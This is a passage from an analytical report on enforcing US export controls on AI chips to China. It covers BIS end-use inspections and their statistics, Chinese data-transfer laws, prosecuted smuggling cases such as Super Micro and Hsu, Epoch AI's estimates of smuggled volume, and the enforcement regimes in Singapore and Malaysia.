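Russia responded differently. Kurland said BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States had already cut off most of the technology these companies might have wanted, so they had little reason to ask Moscow to admit American inspectors.

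The threat works only on companies that still want something from American suppliers, which excludes the operator of a data centre full of Huawei chips or a shell company set up for one purchase. An ordinary Chinese technology company stands to lose mainly its American software, laboratory instruments and spare parts. Advanced AI chips matter less to the threat because their sale to China needs a licence whether or not the buyer is on a list. BIS can also make the threat only once, because after it puts a company on the Entity List, the company and its government have much less to gain by agreeing to a visit.

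### Why China restricts the visits

China's government rejects what it calls American "long-arm jurisdiction" and described the October 2022 chip controls as "bullying". Letting US officials into a Chinese laboratory to enforce those controls would come close to conceding that they apply there. China also has a security concern that most governments would share if the inspectors came from a rival power. An official who looks for one machine will see others and learn who works with them.

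Chinese law also limits what a company may hand over voluntarily. The most relevant provision, Article 36 of the Data Security Law, has been in force since September 2021. It bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so a paper invoice counts. Under Article 48, a company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious, in which case it can also lose its business licence. The managers responsible face personal fines.

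Other laws overlap with it:

- Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (2021) contains the same prohibition for personal information.
- Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018) bars people in China from giving evidence or assistance in foreign criminal cases without official consent.
- Article 32 of the Export Control Law (2020) forbids anyone in China to send abroad information related to export controls if this could endanger national security or interests.

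These laws leave it to the Chinese authorities to decide whether to allow end-use checks, but do not ban them. The authorities can allow a visit and still refuse to let the company hand over its customer records. The Data Security Law cannot be the original reason checks stopped, because they had already stopped when it took effect.

A Chinese company may therefore be put on the Entity List if it refuses BIS's request for records, or fined by its own government if it complies without approval. It can avoid both penalties by persuading the ministry to approve, which is what the 2022 memo was meant to make companies do.

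### How many inspectors there are

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. The Senate subcommittee heard the same number in June 2024. It lists officers in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, and the analyst in Canada. No officer was based in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. Over those two fiscal years, BIS looked in 48 countries for goods on their way to Russia, and nine of those countries had no officer covering them. The 11 officers therefore covered at least 39 countries, an average of more than three each. BIS told the subcommittee that it reached the countries no officer covered only every two to three years.

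The Inspector General counted 2,988 checks of all kinds in the same two years, or roughly 1,500 a year. These numbers are not fully reliable. BIS told the Senate that 1,304 of its checks in those years concerned diversion to Russia, but the auditors found only 676 that its case system labelled as mainly about Russia or Belarus.

BIS's budget was $191 million in 2024, less than the price of two fighter jets according to the subcommittee, and funding for its core work had hardly grown since 2010 after inflation. Congress has since paid for more export control officers. A BIS spokesperson said in November 2026 that the bureau had hired more than 90 enforcement staff that year, according to UDN's *美准中企經手輝達晶片*, a Chinese-language report from Taiwan. The statement does not give the number who will work abroad. The Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many checks it needs, but BIS declined,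 arguing that a target would tempt officers to rush. However, a recent law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on end-use checks, as Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains.

Chips far outnumber the end-use checks that BIS carries out. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors in about a year. He counted two processors per chip, so this was about three million chips, enough for 375,000 eight-chip servers. That is 250 servers for every end-use check, and BIS's checks also have to cover machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else it controls.

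Inspection is more feasible than the ratio suggests, because many of those servers never left the United States and a single data centre can hold thousands of the rest. If 300 foreign sites held most of the exported chips, BIS could visit each one once a year with a fifth of the checks it now makes. Small resellers are harder to cover because there are many of them and they move.

### H200 chips inside China

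The licences that BIS has offered since January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips allow powerful hardware into China, which limits inspections. BIS can check the required laboratory tests from within the United States, but not whether Chinese buyers screen their own customers. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduces a requirement that exporters show their sales to China will not leave American customers short of chips. Total sales of a product to China also may not exceed 50% of its US volume. BIS can check both conditions from company records in the United States. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff on them.

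*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that BIS may lack the staff and the legal authority in China to enforce the rules, even though they look strict. A buyer that sent its customer list directly to BIS to meet the screening condition would need approval under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law. Article 36 may not apply if the buyer sends the list to Nvidia, which is not an enforcement body, but Chinese officials might object if they expected Nvidia to pass it on to BIS.

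In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). About 30% of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

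Very few of the chips arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had been delivered by May, and that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, together a little over 2% of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

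Beijing did more than Washington to hold the number down. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* explains that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, approves each purchase. The commission let the two companies bring about 10,000 chips each to the mainland and wanted most of the rest kept off the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. The low number is therefore not evidence that the US conditions work. The approvals do give the commission a good idea of where the chips are, and it could tell BIS if it chose to.

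#### The companies with empty offices

In November 2026 the New York Times reported that BIS had licensed New Matrix, a 17-month-old Chinese company whose office was vacant (reprinted in the Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*, 2026). Its listed address in a Beijing industrial park was a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the park's managers had no record of the company. According to corporate records, its owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. In September the Times had visited the address of another licensed company, Maginfra, and found a small locked room with a few empty desks. Analysts told the newspaper they believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List.

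BIS had approved both companies to build H200s into servers for other customers, so neither was the final buyer. This may make enforcement harder, since the chips would change hands again inside China and an inspector would need the assembler's records to follow them.

The vacant office is weaker evidence than it seems, because New Matrix moved its registration there only in the autumn, after BIS had approved the company. Its earlier address was a compound on the edge of Beijing where thousands of companies are registered on paper, and a company that assembles servers would presumably do so somewhere else. The article does not report whether a BIS officer visited either company before the licences were issued. An officer on such a visit would have asked to see the assembly plant, and without one BIS should have refused or postponed the licence. According to UDN, BIS replied that it carefully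 reviews the security risks of every application.

### Notice, timing and random samples

The value of a visit depends on how much warning the operator gets. An announced check gives a dishonest operator time to bring servers back, borrow some from another site, or install dummy servers, which smugglers have shown to auditors. It still catches companies that have disappeared or cannot produce the goods. BIS told the Senate subcommittee that about a quarter of its checks do not end in a favourable result, even though it generally arranges them in advance.

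Periodic inspections let officials compare one visit with the next, but the operator can plan around a fixed date. If inspectors come every January, an operator that moves chips out in February has 11 months before anyone checks. Short-notice visits at random times remove that advantage. With a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, inspectors would still come once a year on average, but the operator would never know when it was safe to move chips. However, in about 35% of years there would be no inspection at all.

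During the visit, inspectors do not need to look at every machine. Take a site that should have 1,000 servers, of which 100 are gone. An inspector picks 20 at random from the list and asks to see them. The chance that the first is present is 900/1,000, the chance that the second is also present is 899/999, and so on through the twentieth. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore

1 − (900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981) ≈ 0.88.

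So 20 servers give an 88% chance of discovering that something is wrong. Smaller thefts are much harder to find:

| Servers missing out of 1,000 | Chance of detection, 20 checked | Chance of detection, 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 65% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |

The inspector would have to check about 190 to have an 88% chance of noticing that 10 were gone. The number of checks needed depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. ByteDance's 10,000 H200s would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and if a tenth of those had gone, checking 20 at random would again reveal it 88% of the time. Two people could inspect 20 servers in a day or two, so lack of staff is a poor excuse for not checking a large, known site.

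The calculation assumes that the list of servers is complete, that the inspector chooses which servers to check, and that the operator produces those machines before anyone can move others into their place. It also assumes that the inspector can tell a real server from a fake. If the 100 missing servers have been replaced with dummies and the inspector recognises a dummy only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 88% to about 64%. If the operator chooses which 20 to show, the chance falls to zero. A missing server does not by itself prove diversion, because it may be away for repair, and the inspector would have to check that explanation.

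Inspectors can combine random timing with random sampling. If they had a one-in-twelve chance of visiting each month and checked 20 randomly chosen servers each time, an operator that had sold off a tenth of its servers would have about a 60% chance of being caught within a year. Many companies with a legitimate business to lose would not take that risk. But a foreign government has to agree to the short notice and the random selection, and in China the Ministry of Commerce sets the date.

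## How chips are diverted through third countries, and how many

Smuggled AI chips usually reach China through a country where sellers can lawfully ship them. Someone buys the chips for that country, changes the paperwork or the boxes, and sends the chips on to China. The clearest American example is a fairly small Texas case in which the main defendant has pleaded guilty, so less of the story depends on untested allegations.

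### From a vacant office in Texas to Hong Kong

Alan Hao Hsu founded a company called Hao Global in 2014 and left it idle for ten years. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Hsu began using it in October 2024 to buy H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hao Global's office was a vacant suite. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that such goods could not leave the United States without a licence. In November he went to North Carolina to inspect the chips, then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong, without a licence.

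Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. In an announcement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, prosecutors say he exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. They estimate that only about $50 million worth reached China.

His supplier was well placed to stop him with a know-your-customer check, in which a seller looks into who its customer is, who owns it and whom it serves. A company with no business for a decade and a first deal worth $10.8 million should have failed that check. In a Tampa case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property firm that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. These checks catch obvious front companies but work less well on a buyer with real staff, premises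 and past purchases.

Smugglers could avoid the licence system by lying about the final user. Until November 2026, a US exporter generally needed no licence to send these chips to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore with no link to China. An exporter who lied could therefore ship without applying, and no BIS official looked at the sale beforehand. Exporters now need a licence for most such sales, so BIS sees the buyer's name before the chips leave, although it also licensed New Matrix, the Chinese company with the empty office.

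Officers at the US border can still inspect shipments. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In a related case, prosecutors allege that a New York businessman, Tom Gong, had workers in New Jersey replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company. An undercover agent watched them do it on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Without a tip or an agent inside the warehouse, an officer inspecting the shipment would have seen an unremarkable label and a permitted destination.

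Payments can also expose smuggling. In a complaint against two people behind ALX Solutions, a California exporter, the Department of Justice describes at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the companies that supposedly received the goods paid for them. The money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Hsu also received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. A bank could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the payer with the buyer on the invoice, but banks and shippers rarely see each other's records.

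The transit country's customs service can ask why servers bought for Kuala Lumpur are leaving for Hong Kong, but local law determines whether it may hold them.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a large Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme.

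Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the machines in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders through Super Micro's compliance department, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly forged records naming the buyer as the final user. *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the buyer was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

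The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and press reports often mistake this total for the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors have given a figure for diversion to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers was diverted. Exporters then expected to have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from mid-May, which could explain the hurry. The indictment also alleges, more broadly, that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, reproduces that passage.

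The defendants allegedly hid the missing machines by putting thousands of non-working replicas in their place. Super Micro's compliance staff visited in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors say these were replicas. In December the US Commerce Department arranged its own check. Before it took place, surveillance cameras at the warehouse filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas. Prosecutors allege that Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspecting officer's questions.

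An inspector who compared serial numbers with the exporter's list would have found a match. The ruse required advance notice of the inspection, and it would have failed if anyone had opened a machine or switched it on.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Under his plea agreement, he must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court postponed his trial, which was to start in November 2026, and EconoTimes gives his next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

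Sun's plea establishes his own guilt and is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not decide whether Liaw or Chang is guilty. No court has determined how many of the servers reached China.

### The Lui case

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles that resells and installs computer systems. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he used false paperwork and shipments through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

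According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn money by moving other people's goods, so payments this large to a computer dealer should have prompted someone to ask who the customer was. In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million. He also allegedly gave the American manufacturers documents that named permitted users in permitted countries.

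An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, which is the most serious claim in the case. Lui is charged with conspiracy to break export laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and prosecutors could prove all of these charges without showing who the final buyer was. Everything in the case is still an allegation. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* notes that prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail because he might flee.

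### The Taiwanese case

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, have charged eight or nine people, including staff of both Nvidia's and Super Micro's Taiwanese operations, over 130 Super Micro servers that contained Nvidia's B300 chips. EconoTimes reports nine accused and dates the indictment to 24 August 2026. UDN also gives August but reports eight accused, while Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* places the indictment in September.

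UDN reports that Super Micro sold the servers to a local company, Feihu Technology, for delivery in three stages. When the first two servers arrived, the original customer could not pay, and an intermediary introduced two buyers from mainland China. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China. The other 56 were to travel through Japan, but Taiwan's customs service asked for an export permit for strategic high-tech goods, and forged material in the application exposed the scheme.

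A customs service stopped part of this shipment by asking for a permit that the smugglers could not honestly obtain. The charges, however, are breach of trust and forgery. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for the Nvidia manager, whom they consider the central figure. Feihu's owner and its general manager are on the run. At a hearing in November, a project manager from the company that had provided space for the servers denied any crime. He said that his firm was like a landlord and that customers in the business often move their servers.

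### Whether the buyer could have run the servers

A seller can also ask whether a customer has enough power, cooling and floor space for the machines it has ordered. The necessary arithmetic is simple. An eight-chip B300 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so Feihu's 130 would have needed

130 × 14 = 1,820 kilowatts,

before any allowance for cooling. That is roughly the average demand of 1,500 American homes, and a data centre that rents out space knows whether it can supply it. The seller needs to see the lease and the contract for power, and should ask the data centre to confirm both.

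Prosecutors in Keelung say the Taiwanese sale should have failed at this point. Nvidia and Super Micro sent people to inspect the site on 10 September 2025. According to UDN's account of the indictment, Nvidia's local manager knew that Feihu was passing off a price quotation as a lease and that the rented room could not run 130 such servers. He allegedly hid this from Nvidia's reviewers, concealed that the money came from mainland companies, and pressed for approval before the reviewers had finished. If this is true, Nvidia's procedure did include a test of the site's capacity, but the company's own manager circumvented it.

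The mismatch in the Super Micro case was far larger. The indictment alleges that the Southeast Asian buyer lacked the capacity "to store or use the massive quantities of servers" it was ordering. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers. At an average of 12 kilowatts each, the servers would need about 120 megawatts, the load of a large data centre, which a utility would notice. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, a Russian-language report, says that the buyer became one of Super Micro's biggest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in a single quarter. Super Micro's staff should have asked where the servers were being installed, but the company's co-founder was allegedly part of the scheme.

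A buyer can fail the test without diverting chips. Developers order chips before their buildings are ready because delivery can take months, and a distributor that resells chips may have no data centre. A buyer can also pass and still divert chips, because a real tenant with enough power can move servers out later. Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips includes 2,400 that a broker known as William supplied to a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to the site, but they went to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Even so, a seller that compares orders with power contracts would catch the most extreme cases with little effort, and those cases account for most of the documented volume.

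Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had complied with export law and had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors have demanded information from Nvidia about the Super Micro servers but regard the company as a witness. Attorney General Todd Blanche said he had no reason to call it "anything but a good corporate citizen". Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China* reports that, after Lui's arrest, an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said that Nvidia's work with investigators had led to prosecutions.

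Huang's statement is about what Nvidia believed, but US export law can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Critics want to know what Nvidia asked, because a seller that never asked about power could truthfully say it believed its customer. In many of these cases, though, Nvidia had sold its chips to a server maker, which dealt with the suspicious buyer.

### Counting from the cases

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up the amounts in four prosecutions and arrives at roughly $974 million. The total combines goods that allegedly reached China (Super Micro's $510 million), goods allegedly smuggled over two years (Lui's $300 million), exports and failed attempts together (Hsu's $160 million) and payments received (Janford's $3.89 million), so it doesn't measure any single quantity. It also omits whatever prosecutors have not discovered.

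In a more careful analysis in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent. Epoch used two methods, one based on how chips leave the lawful supply chain and the other on how dealers sell them inside China.

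For the first route, Epoch listed every alleged diversion from 2024 and 2025 that it could find in indictments and investigative journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many were newer and faster than the H100. Two entries make up nearly nine tenths of it:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
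| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All ten others | about 27,000 | about 28,000 |

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors are investigating but have not charged anyone. The other 50,000 or so chips could be in China, in storage or somewhere else, so Epoch's estimate of how many were diverted ranges from none to all of them. For Super Micro, Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

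Epoch then multiplies the reported total by the share of it that is likely to be accurate (a median of 80%), since some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated. It divides the result by the share of smuggling that has come to light (a median of about 25%). It repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to obtain a spread of possible totals.

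The middle values show roughly how this works. Three quarters of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed gap and all of the smaller cases make about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this route, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The two medians differ because the simulation uses each full range instead of its midpoint, but the simple version is close enough to compare the assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others at their middle values.

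| Assumption | Range | Resulting total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling that has come to light | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1,520,000 |
| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | None to all | 430,000 to 780,000 |
| Share of Super Micro's $2.5 billion that reached China | Half to all | 490,000 to 720,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports | 61% to 94% | 460,000 to 710,000 |

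The detection rate matters most. It changes the estimate eightfold, while no other assumption even doubles it. It also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch drew on research that found about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud comes to light. It argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than drug smuggling, since investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it is consistent with detection rates of both 15% and 50%. Epoch gives the range as 10% to 80% in its main discussion but 10% to 60% in a note.

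The Lui case shows that a count of known cases can stay incomplete for years. The alleged shipments ended in 2024, but the charges became public almost two years later, after Epoch had published. At the price of the one order that prosecutors describe, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 H100s. That would add only 3% to Epoch's total for documented cases. It would not necessarily raise the overall estimate, which already allows for smuggling that was not yet public.

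### Counting from the black market

Epoch's second route starts with dealers in China. Chinese law does not forbid them from selling chips that the United States has restricted, so they advertise, and journalists can call them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

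Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year. It uses ranges of 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and generally 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when Washington had stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips was sold in those months. Epoch then adds chips that companies bring in without a dealer, which it estimates at about 18% of the total. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

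This method shows that restricted chips were widely available in China, and it can detect goods from schemes that prosecutors have not found. It cannot measure volume precisely. Dealers who talk to reporters may exaggerate their sales, two shops may advertise the same stock, and a chip that a wholesaler sells to a retailer can be counted in both their figures.

Epoch averages the two estimates, which produces a narrower range than either gives alone. Averaging reduces error if the mistakes in each are independent, but here they are only partly so. Some smuggling cases appear in both lists, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

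### Other estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk then used their figure as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI converts all of them to H100-equivalents:

| Period | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
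|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

Much of the difference comes from the mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch assumes a larger share of H100s and H200s and a smaller share of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. This is plausible because the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times both describe Blackwell chips in China or on their way there.

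The ranges overlap a great deal, but this is weaker confirmation than three separate studies would provide, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS result and Epoch's black-market calculation follows CNAS on the number of dealers and how much each sells. If CNAS misjudged the typical dealer, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch's list of diversion cases is the main independent check, but it depends on the detection rate.

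Construction plans provide another kind of evidence. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang. It relied on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, which are useful partly because they were not written for American investigators. They show that buyers expected to find restricted chips in large numbers. But a company may never obtain the chips it plans for, or may exaggerate a project to win local approval. The figure also covers only some projects in one region. It is consistent with Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, but would be almost as consistent with half or twice that many.

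### The share of China's computing power

The smuggling cases Epoch documented alone equal about a quarter of the computing power China had bought legally or produced itself by the end of 2025, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up around 19% of China's total at the low end of Epoch's range, 35% at the median estimate and 57% at the high end. The median estimate is also about three times the computing power of all the H20s China legally imported before the April 2025 restrictions.

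If smuggled chips supplied a fifth of China's AI computing power, the controls would have a serious leak but would still be holding back most of what Chinese companies wanted. If they supplied over half, China would have obtained more AI computing power by breaking the controls than by all lawful and domestic means combined. The evidence supports a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents fairly well, since even a cautious reading of the Super Micro case contributes about 70,000 and some smuggling must have gone unnoticed. It is not strong enough to show with much confidence whether the share is closer to a fifth or a half.

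## What transit and host countries enforce, and how they are pressed to do more

A US licence requirement is not local law in Singapore or Malaysia, so customs officers there cannot hold a shipment of servers merely because it breaches one. Malaysia would have a duty to enforce US rules only if it had agreed to do so in a treaty or if the UN Security Council had required it. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control the export, transit and transhipment of materials related to weapons of mass destruction. The Council has imposed no similar duty for AI chips, and China could veto any attempt to do so.

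Most governments also see little to gain from enforcing foreign export law as such. Their courts would have to apply rules that Washington has reversed more than once since 2022, and China, which restricts rare earth exports, could ask them to enforce its controls too.

### Which local laws smugglers break

Smugglers often break local law by misdescribing their goods to customs. An officer who opens a box marked "computer parts" and finds complete AI servers can seize it, whatever US law requires. But if a trader truthfully declares "AI servers for Hong Kong", the rules on declarations give the officer no reason to stop the shipment.

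Free trade zones make false declarations harder to find. Traders can unload, store, combine and reship goods in these zones without paying import duty, because the goods have not formally entered the country. Customs officers can still open boxes there, but they have less reason to when no duty is at stake and the port competes on speed. A shipment can also leave a zone with new papers that show only the last leg of its journey.

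Police can investigate a buyer for fraud even after the servers have left the country. A buyer who got them by falsely promising to keep them may have defrauded the manufacturer.

Strategic trade acts are the nearest local equivalent to US export controls. They require a permit to export certain goods, and many also cover goods in transit. Their lists mostly follow those of international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on which military and dual-use goods to control. The United States created its AI chip categories on its own, so a chip on the American list may not be on other countries' lists. Most of these acts also have a catch-all clause for unlisted goods, but it usually applies when the trader knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. A shipment to a commercial AI data centre in China does not clearly meet that condition.

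### Singapore

Breaking US export law is not in itself an offence in Singapore, so its prosecutors have brought fraud charges instead. In February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The men had allegedly misled suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, about who would use the servers. The servers were then sent to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said at the time that he did not know whether that was their final destination. The fraud charges did not depend on the destination, because the alleged crime was complete once the men had lied to the suppliers.

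A fraud case needs someone who was deceived. If the supplier never asked where the servers were going, or knew and sold them anyway, there may be no fraud to prosecute. A buyer who meant to keep the servers but sold them a year later may not have deceived anyone.

Fraud law is useful to Singapore because so much of its chip trade is invoiced there but shipped elsewhere. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Police can still seize the invoices and question the people who signed them, even though customs officers cannot inspect the chips.

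Wong said on 17 November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to get around them. He also offered to facilitate US checks. Singapore had already facilitated one in June 2025, when US officials checked a shipment on site at Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips make up a large part of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating Megaspeed and other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations. HeadTopics reports that Singapore barred Alice Huang, whom it investigated in the same probe, from re-entering the country.

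Wong said of the chips inside Singapore, "We know exactly how they are deployed". The claim is plausible for a small country with few large data centres, but it covers only the 1% inside Singapore. If a Singaporean company keeps its servers in Johor or Jakarta, Singapore can demand the company's records but cannot let American inspectors into the building.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore by making unreported exports of AI chips an offence. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or moving high-performance US AI chips through Malaysia needed a strategic trade permit. Traders must give at least 30 days' notice when they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that an unlisted item will be misused. The ministry relied on the catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and said it was considering adding the chips to the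 act's list. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand.

Smugglers are unlikely to give notice, but the missing permit lets customs officers hold a shipment even if its papers are accurate, without proving who the final user is. The legal basis is less secure than a listing would be, because Parliament wrote the catch-all clause with weapons of mass destruction in mind. A trader could argue in court that a shipment to a Chinese internet company falls outside it. The requirement also applies only when chips leave or pass through Malaysia, so it does not affect a data centre there that rents its chips to Chinese customers.

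#### The seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport

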